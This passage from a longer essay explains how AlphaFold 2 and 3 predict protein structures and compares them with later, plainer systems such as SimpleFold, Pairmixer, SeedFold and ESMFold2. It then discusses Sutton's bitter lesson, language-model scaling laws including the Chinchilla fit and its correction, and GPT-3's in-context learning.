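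AlphaFold 1 and its rivals computed statistics about these paired changes. A network like those that recognise images turned a grid of the statistics into a grid of distances, and a separate procedure then looked for a shape that fitted the distances. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe how AlphaFold 2 instead takes the alignment itself as input to the network, and training determines what the network looks for.

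AlphaFold 2 works on two tables at once. One holds the alignment, with a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein. The other, the pair table, has an entry for every pair of positions, or 90,000 entries for a protein of 300 amino acids. Each entry is a list of 128 numbers that represent how the two positions relate, including how far apart they are likely to be.

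The main part of the network, called the Evoformer, has 48 blocks. Each block does three things:

1. It updates the alignment table using attention, the operation in transformers that lets each position draw on information from others. The pair table influences which positions it draws on.
2. For each pair of positions, it multiplies the numbers in their two columns, sequence by sequence, and adds the results to the pair table. This lets the network pick up columns that change together.
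3. It updates the pair table by combining its entries in groups of three.

### Triangle updates

The last of these steps relies on geometry. Suppose position i is 5 ångströms from position j, and j is 6 ångströms from position k. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) Then i and k can't be more than 11 Å apart or less than 1 Å apart. If a table of distances breaks this rule, no real shape can fit it. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates the entry for each pair i and j using the other two sides of the triangle, i–k and j–k, for every k.

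It does this in two ways. The simpler is triangle multiplication. Leaving out some details, the update is

new z_ij = z_ij + Σ_k (A z_ik) × (B z_jk)

Here z_ij is the list of numbers for the pair i and j, A and B are grids of learned parameters, and the sum runs over every position k. The multiplication is element by element. The other way, triangle attention, weights each position k according to what the three entries contain.

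Both operations make the rule easier to learn by bringing together the three entries it concerns, but they don't force the distances to obey it. Researchers call a built-in preference like this an inductive bias. The operations require a lot of computation, because a protein of 300 amino acids has 27 million combinations of i, j and k, and one twice as long has eight times as many. This is the main reason other groups later tried to do without triangle updates, and their attempts provide much of the evidence on whether AlphaFold needed them.

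### From the pair table to a shape

A second part of the network, the structure module, turns the pair table into three-dimensional coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point and face the same way, and the module moves and turns them in several rounds. It can break the bonds that join the chain as it does this, so it can correct every part of the protein at once without one part dragging the others along. Late in training, a penalty discourages broken bonds, and after each prediction a conventional physics program repairs those that remain. The repair makes the shape chemically plausible but no more accurate overall.

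The module also uses a form of attention that gives the same result whatever the position and orientation of the whole protein, so the network doesn't have to learn from examples that a protein turned upside down is still the same protein.

To measure how wrong a predicted shape is, the training procedure lines up one amino acid in the prediction with the same amino acid in the true structure, measures how far every atom is from its correct place, and repeats this for each amino acid in turn. The loss is

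loss = average over all k and i of min(d_ki, cap)

where d_ki is the error in the position of atom i after lining up amino acid k. The cap limits the influence of atoms that are very far off. Comparing only the distances between atoms would have been simpler, but a protein and its mirror image have exactly the same distances, and living things almost always use only one of the two forms. Jumper and colleagues' loss can tell them apart because each amino acid has an orientation as well as a position.

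Finally, the network takes its own output as a new input and repeats the whole process, which is called recycling. With three repeats, a protein passes through 192 blocks. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to read out the predicted shape after each block. The network found the right shape for some proteins within the first few blocks, but for ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the pieces almost to the end.

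### Training and results

AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by April 2018. To get more out of this data, Jumper and colleagues hid or changed random entries in the alignments and trained the network to restore them, a method borrowed from language models. They also trained AlphaFold on its own predictions, a technique they call self-distillation.

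For self-distillation, DeepMind first trained a network on measured structures and used it to predict the shapes of about 356,000 proteins. They kept the predictions with the highest confidence and trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from measured structures. The first network made its predictions from full alignments, and the new one was trained to reproduce them from partial ones. This is a little like AlphaZero, in which the network was trained to match the results of a longer search. But AlphaZero's games ended in a definite win, loss or draw, while AlphaFold's predictions for these proteins were judged only by the network's own confidence estimates.

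Training AlphaFold took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores. That is modest compared with the 5,000 TPUs that generated AlphaZero's training games, although the figure excludes any computing DeepMind used for earlier designs.

At the CASP14 contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2's predictions had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 Å for its best rival. The backbone is the main chain, without the side groups that distinguish one amino acid from another. Counting all atoms, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 got an overall ranking score of 244.0, while the second-placed group got 92.1.

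AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and not closely similar to anything in it, and found a median error of 1.46 Å. AlphaFold 2 estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, so biologists can tell which parts to trust.

### What AlphaFold 3 changed

Proteins function mostly by binding to other molecules. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, extended the system to DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs. The earlier structure module was built around amino acids and was awkward to use for these molecules, so they removed much of the protein-specific design.

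AlphaFold 3 processes the alignment in only 4 blocks. The other 48 blocks, called the Pairformer, work mainly on the pair table and still use triangle updates. A diffusion module, similar to the systems that generate images, replaces the structure module. During training, it receives atom positions with random noise added and learns to recover the true ones. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. The module has no built-in treatment of rotation and no special rules for most chemical bonds. Abramson and colleagues had some reason to expect this to work, because they had already found that AlphaFold 2 lost only a little accuracy without most of the structure module's complexity.

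The simpler design caused new problems. Many proteins have loose regions with no fixed shape, and the diffusion module tended to produce false, orderly structures for them. To prevent this, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data, since that version represented loose regions as long open loops. AlphaFold 3 also got the handedness of molecules wrong in 4.4% of cases on one test, a mistake AlphaFold 2's loss had been designed to avoid.

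Even so, AlphaFold 3 did better than specialised tools in all but one category its developers tested. On 428 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, it beat conventional docking programs, which predict where a molecule will attach, even though those programs used information from the measured structures. AlphaFold 3 is still a narrow system, but it is broader than the tools it beat, so its success is evidence against the view that a system always does better by sticking to a smaller task.

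### Root-node problems

Kohli uses AlphaFold to argue for a way of choosing research problems. He looks for what he calls "root node" problems, scientific bottlenecks whose removal would make many other discoveries possible. He prefers those that scientists don't expect traditional methods to solve within ten years. DeepMind then brings together a team from several disciplines, builds tools specifically for the problem, and keeps working until it succeeds.

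He thinks protein structure suited AI because it had a vast number of possible shapes to search, a clear and measurable goal, and a large supply of data from decades of experiments. Hassabis gives nearly the same list, but would also accept a simulator in place of the data.

AlphaFold supports the idea that solving one such problem can help with many others. Kohli reports that more than three million scientists in 190 countries have used its database. His group also built on AlphaFold to make AlphaMissense, which predicts whether changing a single amino acid is likely to cause disease. His example from materials science is less conclusive so far. GNoME, a DeepMind system that looks for new crystals, proposed 2.2 million materials and predicted that 380,000 would be stable. Kohli acknowledges that laboratories still have to make and test the promising ones, and a material can be stable without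 being useful.

The three conditions seem to be a good guide to which problems AI might solve, but they can't be enough alone. Throughout the slow years after 1994, protein structure prediction had a vast search space, a clear goal and a growing archive of measured structures. Researchers also needed better methods, and many of these came from work on other problems. Attention and the training on hidden entries came from work on language, and self-distillation came from image recognition. Recycling is closely related to methods in computer vision. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) also credits decades of laboratory measurements and earlier statistical methods for predicting structure.

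AlphaFold therefore gives only partial support to the claim that new methods come from targeted problems. The triangle updates and the structure module do seem to have come from the work on proteins. But DeepMind would have had much less to build on if researchers working on language and images hadn't already developed attention. To judge Kohli's strategy as a whole, we would also want to know how many root-node problems similar teams had tried and failed to solve.

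### What "largely solved" leaves open

John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem of predicting protein structures. He was referring only to that task, not to all of structural biology. Many proteins belong to larger assemblies, and many switch between shapes as they work. Predicting these changes and predicting how other molecules will bind to each shape "certainly aren't fully solved yet", Moult said in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026).

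AlphaFold 3 has the same limitation. Cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins, is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when a drug is bound, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. Abramson and colleagues point out that structure-prediction systems predict static structures like those in the Protein Data Bank, and that running AlphaFold 3 repeatedly doesn't produce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution.

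Moult thinks DeepMind chose protein structure because it would be clear whether the company had succeeded. This is a sensible way to choose a problem, but it affects what we can conclude from the result. The data and the contest mostly covered single, fixed shapes, and so did the success. Moving proteins matter at least as much to biology, but there is less data about them and no equally simple way to score predictions.

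### Design or data?

The CASP14 results provide some evidence that AlphaFold's design mattered. Every entrant could use the Protein Data Bank and the large sequence databases. DeepMind also used a database built specially for the purpose, but it was public and several other teams used it too. The runner-up's median error was still almost three times AlphaFold's. Differences in data can't easily explain that gap, although differences in computing power, staff and engineering skill might explain part of it.

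Jumper and colleagues also ran ablations, removing components one at a time and training the network again. They found that many components contributed to accuracy. Recycling helped markedly for little extra training time. Self-distillation improved accuracy considerably, though the network was already highly accurate without it. Networks with only one of the two triangle operations still produced accurate structures, but networks with both were more accurate.

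AlphaFold 2's accuracy also depended on data. It was much less accurate with fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than about 100 made little difference. Jumper and colleagues reran the CASP14 proteins without one or both of two databases that mainly hold sequences from microbes in places like soil and seawater. Removing either database lowered the average score by less than one point out of 100, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

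These experiments show that the components helped a network of AlphaFold's size, trained on the data available in 2020. They leave open whether a plainer network could have performed as well with more data or more parameters. Other researchers have since tested this in several ways.

### SimpleFold: a plain transformer

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, asks whether protein prediction needs a specialised network. Its model uses standard transformer blocks, without an alignment, pair table or triangle updates, and the largest version has 3 billion parameters. This approach fits Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", his argument that general methods with more computation eventually beat built-in knowledge.

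SimpleFold learns by flow matching, a method close to diffusion. The training procedure mixes the true atom positions x with random positions ε:

x_t = t × x + (1 − t) × ε

The atoms are in random positions at t = 0 and in their correct positions at t = 1. The network learns to predict x − ε, the direction in which each atom should move. To predict a new structure, it starts from random positions and moves the atoms in the predicted directions in small steps. Wang and colleagues rotate the training examples at random so that the network learns that rotation doesn't change a protein, rather than building this fact into the network.

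SimpleFold uses the output of ESM2, a protein language model, instead of an alignment. ESM2 learned to predict missing amino acids from a very large collection of sequences, much as a text model learns to predict words. ESMFold is therefore the most informative comparison, because it is an older system that also uses a protein language model but keeps the pair table and triangle updates. Wang and colleagues report the following average scores, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. CAMEO22 is the easier set, with 183 proteins, and the CASP14 set has 70.

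| System | Source of evolutionary clues | Triangle updates | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | Language model | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold (3 billion parameters) | Language model | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold did about as well as ESMFold, a little worse on one test set and a little better on the other. This suggests that a plain transformer can do without triangle updates if it is large enough and has enough training data. Both systems were far behind AlphaFold 2 on the harder proteins. Since ESMFold has triangle updates, the gap is more likely due to both systems' lack of alignments than to SimpleFold's lack of triangle updates. Wang and colleagues suggest other causes, including AlphaFold 2's use of similar known structures as templates.

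SimpleFold also improved with size, scoring 0.611 on the CASP14 set with 100 million parameters and 0.720 with 3 billion. It also seems to be better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting how proteins move, one of the tasks Moult describes as unsolved. SimpleFold had no extra training for this task, but the variation among its predictions for a protein matched simulations of protein movement more closely than AlphaFold 2's did, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.10 on one measure.

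These results are hard to interpret mainly because of where the training data came from. Laboratories had measured only about 160,000 of the structures SimpleFold learned from. The other 9 million or so were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which both use triangle updates, so SimpleFold learned about protein shapes mostly from the output of specialised networks. When Wang and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter version on different amounts of data, it tended to do better as they added predicted structures to the measured ones.

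Training on predicted structures, as SimpleFold did, is a legitimate method that AlphaFold 2 also used. But AlphaFold 2's predictions came from a network of the same design, which had learned from measured structures. SimpleFold shows that a plain transformer can learn what specialised networks have already learned, but not that it could have done so in 2020 from measured structures alone.

SimpleFold also has some built-in knowledge. Part of its loss compares the distances between nearby atoms, and a chemistry program supplies the typical shape of each amino acid.

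### Pairmixer and TriHyena: removing triangle updates

Other groups have changed AlphaFold 3's design one part at a time, which makes it easier to see what each part does. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* (Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues, 2025) describes Pairmixer, a version of Boltz-1, which is an open system modelled on AlphaFold 3. Pairmixer keeps triangle multiplication but has no triangle attention. It matched Boltz-1's accuracy with 34% less training and ran four times as fast on long inputs.

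They also trained a version with a plain transformer in place of the pair-table updates, modified to make the comparison as fair as they could. It was less accurate than Pairmixer at every size they tried, even with the same training time. Pairmixer was better on 93.7% of the test structures when they scored distances between nearby atoms, and on 74.7% when they scored the overall shape. The difference was especially large for antibodies bound to their targets. Pairmixer and the original each gave acceptable predictions for 23% of these, compared with 8% for the plain transformer, although there were only 70 test cases.

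RNA was an exception, with the plain transformer scoring 0.61, compared with 0.59 for Pairmixer and 0.58 for the original. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues think this is because there is little RNA training data. If so, the result is weak evidence against the idea that built-in structure helps most when data is scarce, but the test had only 27 RNA structures and the differences are slight.

Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues (2026), in *Triangles Are All You Need*, went further with an operation called TriHyena. Like the triangle updates, it changes the entry for i and j by combining information from every third position k. But it uses only the entries linking i and k, weighted by how far apart j and k are along the chain, and leaves out the pair-table entry for j and k, the third side of the triangle. It therefore needs much less computation for long proteins, because doubling the length multiplies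 the work by a little over four instead of eight.

Moradzadeh and colleagues trained three small versions of RosettaFold-3, a system like AlphaFold 3, and tested them on 1,206 structures. The scores below give the fraction of distances between nearby atoms that are right. The scores are low because the training was kept short, so only the differences between versions matter.

| Version | Single proteins | Protein–protein contacts | Protein–small molecule contacts |
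|---|---|---|---|
| Both triangle operations | 0.641 | 0.290 | 0.425 |
| TriHyena instead of triangle attention | 0.644 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| TriHyena instead of both | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.386 |

Replacing triangle attention did not lower accuracy, which agrees with Pairmixer's results. Replacing both operations made little difference to accuracy on single proteins but lowered it by about 0.04 where molecules touch. For single proteins, a network can do almost as well with an operation that ignores one side of the triangle, so the argument about triangle sides that motivated AlphaFold 2's design may explain less than it seems to.

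The loss at the contacts is harder to interpret because the experiment can't separate the absence of true triangle updates from two other possible causes. TriHyena depends on the order of positions along a chain, but the order in which two separate molecules are listed is arbitrary. Moradzadeh and colleagues also trained on pieces of at most 256 units and tested on structures of up to 1,100.

### SeedFold: a larger network and more data

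*SeedFold* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, kept AlphaFold 3's general design and tested three ways to make it bigger: adding more Pairformer blocks, adding more layers to the part that produces coordinates, and giving each entry in the pair table more numbers. The last of these worked best. Going from 128 to 256 numbers per entry increased the network from 432 million to 533 million parameters. Doubling the number of blocks increased it to 582 million but helped less. Going from 256 to 512 numbers per entry gave a smaller improvement than going from 128 to 256.

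This makes it harder to treat design and scale as competing explanations. SeedFold improved with size, but the gain depended on where the extra parameters went. They helped most in the pair table, the central feature of AlphaFold's specialised design.

Zhou and colleagues also trained on far more data, 26.5 million structures in all. That was 147 times the number that laboratories had measured, and nearly all the structures that laboratories had not measured were AlphaFold 2's predictions. Zhou and colleagues say they needed so many because AlphaFold 3's coordinate module has less built-in geometry than AlphaFold 2's, and general-purpose transformers tend to do badly with little data. When Zhou and colleagues removed the predicted structures partway through training, accuracy on single proteins fell at once.

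On FoldBench, a collection of prediction tests, SeedFold beat AlphaFold 3 on antibodies bound to their targets (53.2% to 47.9%) and slightly on pairs of proteins (74.0% to 72.9%). It did worse on proteins bound to DNA (72.6% to 79.2%) and on DNA and RNA alone. The AlphaFold 2 predictions added to its training data were all of proteins, so this is roughly what we would expect if the added data were responsible for much of the gain. But SeedFold also did better on proteins bound to RNA, which fits that explanation less well. The results do show that a network trained mainly on AlphaFold 2's predictions can outperform AlphaFold 3 on some tasks.

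### ESMFold2: learning from sequences

Protein language models can train on more data without relying on AlphaFold's predictions, because they need only sequences, not structures, and there are billions of natural sequences. Biohub (2026), a research institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, trained a model called ESMC on about 2.8 billion of them. ESMC learned to predict the amino acids that evolution selects. ESMFold2 then uses what ESMC has learned about a sequence to predict its three-dimensional structure. Moradzadeh and colleagues list ESMFold2 and SimpleFold among the approaches that remove triangle updates entirely.

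Biohub reports that ESMFold2, even without an alignment, predicts how antibodies bind to their targets better than AlphaFold 3 does. When given the same alignments as AlphaFold 3, it was the strongest system in Biohub's tests on both antibodies and other pairs of proteins. Biohub also used it to design small proteins that attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology, and between 36% and 88% of the designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target.

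This is better evidence for scale than SimpleFold provides, because ESMC learned from natural data rather than another network's predictions. It is also the only result here that casts real doubt on whether triangle updates are necessary where molecules touch. However, antibodies may be a favourable test for ESMC. An antibody and its target don't evolve together over millions of years as the parts of a single protein do, so an alignment provides less information about how they fit, and a system loses less by doing without one.

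Independent scientists were impressed but had reservations. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, said his biggest question was how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). His team had found that the first ESMFold was not especially good at these. Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT noted that other open systems had also produced impressive results on interacting proteins, and that Biohub hadn't compared ESMFold2 with them directly. AlphaFold 3 was two years old by then, so we learn less about which design is best from ESMFold2 beating it than we would from a comparison with newer systems.

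### Where the results agree

The evidence is clearest for AlphaFold 2's structure module, which looks unnecessary. AlphaFold 3, SimpleFold, Pairmixer and SeedFold all produce coordinates with more general methods, and some of them are more accurate than AlphaFold 2. Triangle attention also looks unnecessary, because two groups removed it in different ways without losing accuracy. The evidence on the pair table is more mixed. In both experiments that replaced its triangle updates and kept most of the system unchanged, accuracy fell most clearly where molecules touch, but ESMFold2 does well on those cases.

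All of these systems still depend on evolutionary information, whether they look up related sequences or use a language model that has learned from them. The systems with less built-in geometry have generally needed more training examples. AlphaFold 3 trained partly on an earlier AlphaFold's predictions to correct its diffusion module's errors, and SimpleFold and SeedFold trained on millions of predicted structures.

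The most plausible explanation is that AlphaFold's specialised design was a large part of why it succeeded in 2020, when there were few structures to learn from, and that such design has mattered less since, partly because AlphaFold itself supplied many more structures. If so, the specialised work may have made the plainer systems possible sooner, so their success doesn't show that it was wasted. That would support the claim that working on targeted problems speeds up progress, at least within biology. It would also mean that built-in knowledge can be very useful for a few years and then become unnecessary.

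As networks have become plainer, the methods have become more general, but the trained systems have not. SimpleFold uses much the same transformer blocks as systems that generate images, but its trained network can only predict protein structures. ESMC was trained in much the same way as a language model, but on proteins, and it can't process English text. The work since AlphaFold 2 therefore weakens the case for designing a new kind of network for each scientific problem, but it doesn't settle whether a single trained model could handle proteins along with everything else.

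## The case for scale and general-purpose models

Neural networks for proteins have become simpler in design since 2020 as researchers have trained them on more examples. People who credit AI progress to scale think the whole field works this way. They claim that simple, general methods overtake carefully designed ones as computing power grows, and that a single large model, trained on broad enough data, can do most of the jobs that used to need separate systems. The two claims don't always go together. Richard Sutton, who wrote the best-known statement of the first, doubts that language models are the right way to build such a general system.

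### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". He thinks researchers keep missing this because the available computing power hardly changes during a typical project, so the easiest way to improve a program is to add what experts know about the problem. That works at first, but the added knowledge makes the program more complicated and harder to scale up, and its performance levels off. Meanwhile, computation gets much cheaper, and someone uses it to get better results with a simpler method.

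His examples come from four fields. In chess, Deep Blue's massive search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In Go, programmers spent years using knowledge of the game to avoid searching, until large-scale search and learning made that work irrelevant. In a 1970s speech recognition competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical models beat programs containing facts about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced early programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes their designers had specified.

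McCarthy regretted that programmers had given up some ideas to win the same chess match, but Sutton thinks those ideas were holding them back.

Sutton counts self-play as support for his lesson because a program that plays against itself can turn any amount of computation into practice. AlphaZero is therefore evidence for his view as well as for the value of working on games. But he was writing about methods and didn't argue that one program should do everything, so a program that only plays board games fits his lesson.

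Sutton's lesson is hard to test because he accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term and doesn't say how long the short term lasts. Plainer networks took years to narrow AlphaFold 2's lead, which fits the lesson, but telling a biologist in 2018 to wait for more computation would have been poor advice. Sutton also chose four examples that fit. A fair test would count the problems where built-in knowledge still gives better results. Even in vision, one of the four, the networks of 2019 still had convolution built in, as he acknowledges.

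### Why predicting text rewards broad competence

A general method produces a general system only if the system trains on something broad. Language models train on text split into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the average over the text of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. For a single token, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Nobody has to label the text, because it already shows which token comes next.

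In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) gave the fullest early explanation of why such a simple task might produce broad ability. Branwen follows the loss, measured in bits per character, as it falls during training. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers it to about 5, and learning to spell words lowers it to between 3 and 4. Learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. Branwen estimates that people reach about 0.7.

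The later improvements are small but need much more knowledge. Suppose a sentence says that Janelle ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that understands pronouns perfectly will beat one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. The remaining errors involve things like whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. Branwen concludes that a model can remove the last errors only by learning the causes, facts and motives that the text depends on.

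A network trained on a small collection of text can memorise the sums it has seen more easily than it can learn to add. But a very large collection contains too many sums to memorise, so eventually the network predicts better by learning a general rule for addition.

Branwen had found this argument unconvincing for years because it shows only what perfect prediction would require, and training might never achieve it. The necessary text might not exist, or the network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Only experiments could provide evidence about how far prediction would improve.

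### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss fell smoothly as a power law, meaning that each doubling of size, data or computation multiplied the loss by a fixed fraction. With plenty of data, the law for the number of parameters N was

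L = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so it falls by about 5%. For computation the exponent was only 0.050. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation.

Two other results supported the case for scale. First, the network's proportions made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues varied only the proportions of a transformer, however, so this doesn't show that the basic design is unimportant. Second, when they tested their models on books and Wikipedia instead of the kind of web pages used in training, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in step with the loss on web pages. So the models were learning something about text in general.

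"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended using ten times the computation to train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers broadly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed that this advice was wrong in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier experiments had mostly used smaller models, and had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, should shrink towards the end of training. The loss partway through a long schedule is therefore higher than a short run with its own schedule would have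 reached, so Kaplan and colleagues underestimated what smaller amounts of training could do.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

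They tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as many tokens. The two needed about the same computation. The formula gives these values:

| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.083 | 0.052 |
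| Loss from limited training (B/D^β) | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Gopher's size adds less to its loss, but its shortage of data adds much more. A model with a loss of 1.94 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens.

Despite the seemingly small difference of 0.05, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

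### The 2024 correction

The published constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original charts and refitted the formula. One of the original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The published uncertainty was also far too small, since such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

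The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla instead of 1.94. The best model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), where C is the amount of training compute, so α and β determine how to divide compute between model size and training data. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model on Chinchilla's scale, which contradicted both the 20 used for Chinchilla and the results of the researchers' two other methods. The new constants give about 20.

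The correction matters more for forecasts of how much scaling can still achieve. Besiroglu and colleagues put the unavoidable loss at 1.82 instead of 1.69, which reduces Chinchilla's gap above the best possible loss from 0.25 to 0.16. The rule for dividing a budget between model size and data is therefore much more secure than any estimate of the room left for improvement.

According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), nobody has a settled explanation for why the loss follows a power law. These formulas summarize experiments, and a trend without a known cause could stop without warning. The formulas are also no longer a full guide to practice. Developers now often train smaller models on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

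### What the loss leaves out

The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which need no special skill, so developers can't use it to predict which abilities a model will have. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects but worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. In college mathematics, Chinchilla scored 32% and Gopher 37%, while guessing would score 25%.

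Some people thought this gap between loss and ability would undermine the case for scale. An early sceptical essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted that people would make wonderful things with larger models but predicted that the models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. It expected them to get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but predicted that "little will come of it".

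That forecast was wrong, as the gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad shows. But the models that reason well have had extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, so their success doesn't show that lower loss alone would have been enough.

### What GPT-3 showed

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to each new task by training it further on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried a simpler method, which they called in-context learning. They put an instruction, perhaps 10 to 100 worked examples and a new case into the prompt, then let the model continue the text without changing its parameters.

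GPT-3 beat the best earlier results on some tests in this way and fell short on others. The figures are percentages correct.

| Test | Best earlier result | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply a passage's last word) | 68.0 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 68.0 | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions (detailed factual questions) | 44.5 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
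| HellaSwag (choose a sensible ending) | 85.6 | 78.9 | 79.3 |

The TriviaQA result is the most striking because the earlier system had trained on that task and could look up passages in 21 million documents, while GPT-3 used only its parameters and the prompt. But the same earlier system scored far higher than GPT-3 on Natural Questions, and GPT-3 also did badly on some reading comprehension tests. In 2020, then, specialised training was still often the better choice for a single task, though GPT-3 had the advantage that it could attempt all of them.

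Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, so the effect of size can be measured. Examples in the LAMBADA prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. On most tasks, larger models gained more from examples. This was the best evidence at the time that scale could produce a new and useful kind of flexibility, and nobody had designed the network specifically to learn from its prompt.

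"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognising tasks it had seen in training. GPT-3 could unscramble words and use an invented word correctly after reading its definition, which is harder to explain by memory alone. A fault in the filter let some test questions into the training data, but the paper found that this had little effect on most results.

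### The strong scaling hypothesis

Branwen took GPT-3 as support for the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they can train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything at once. On this view, researchers don't need a separate invention for memory, planning or language.

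Branwen contrasted this with a weak scaling hypothesis and attributed that view to DeepMind. According to the weak version, researchers still have to find the right algorithm for each part of intelligence, much as evolution produced the parts of a brain, and can then scale each one up. Branwen thought this difference explained why OpenAI built GPT-3 and DeepMind didn't, although DeepMind had the computers, money and staff.

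GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation to train as AlphaGo Zero, according to estimates cited in Branwen's essay. Yet AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, while GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. This difference in breadth must come largely from the data and the training task rather than the amount of computation. That supports the case for general-purpose models, but it also counts slightly against the view that computation explains everything.

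Branwen also acknowledged how little the hypothesis predicted. He knew of nobody who had forecast that in-context learning would appear at GPT-3's size, and nobody could say which abilities a given further drop in the loss would bring. The hypothesis has predicted the general direction of progress well but has been much less useful for predicting particular abilities.

### Scaling beyond pretraining

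Developers now also scale reinforcement learning and inference-time compute. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest rose steadily with both. The Chinchilla formula has no term for either, so developers can't use it to predict a reasoning model's performance.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, thinks the principle hasn't changed. He worked on both the Kaplan and GPT-3 papers while at OpenAI. In *Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a document he wrote in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it, he proposed that clever new techniques matter very little compared with a few basic things, including computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training goal that leaves room for improvement however large the model gets, such as predicting text or earning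 reward.

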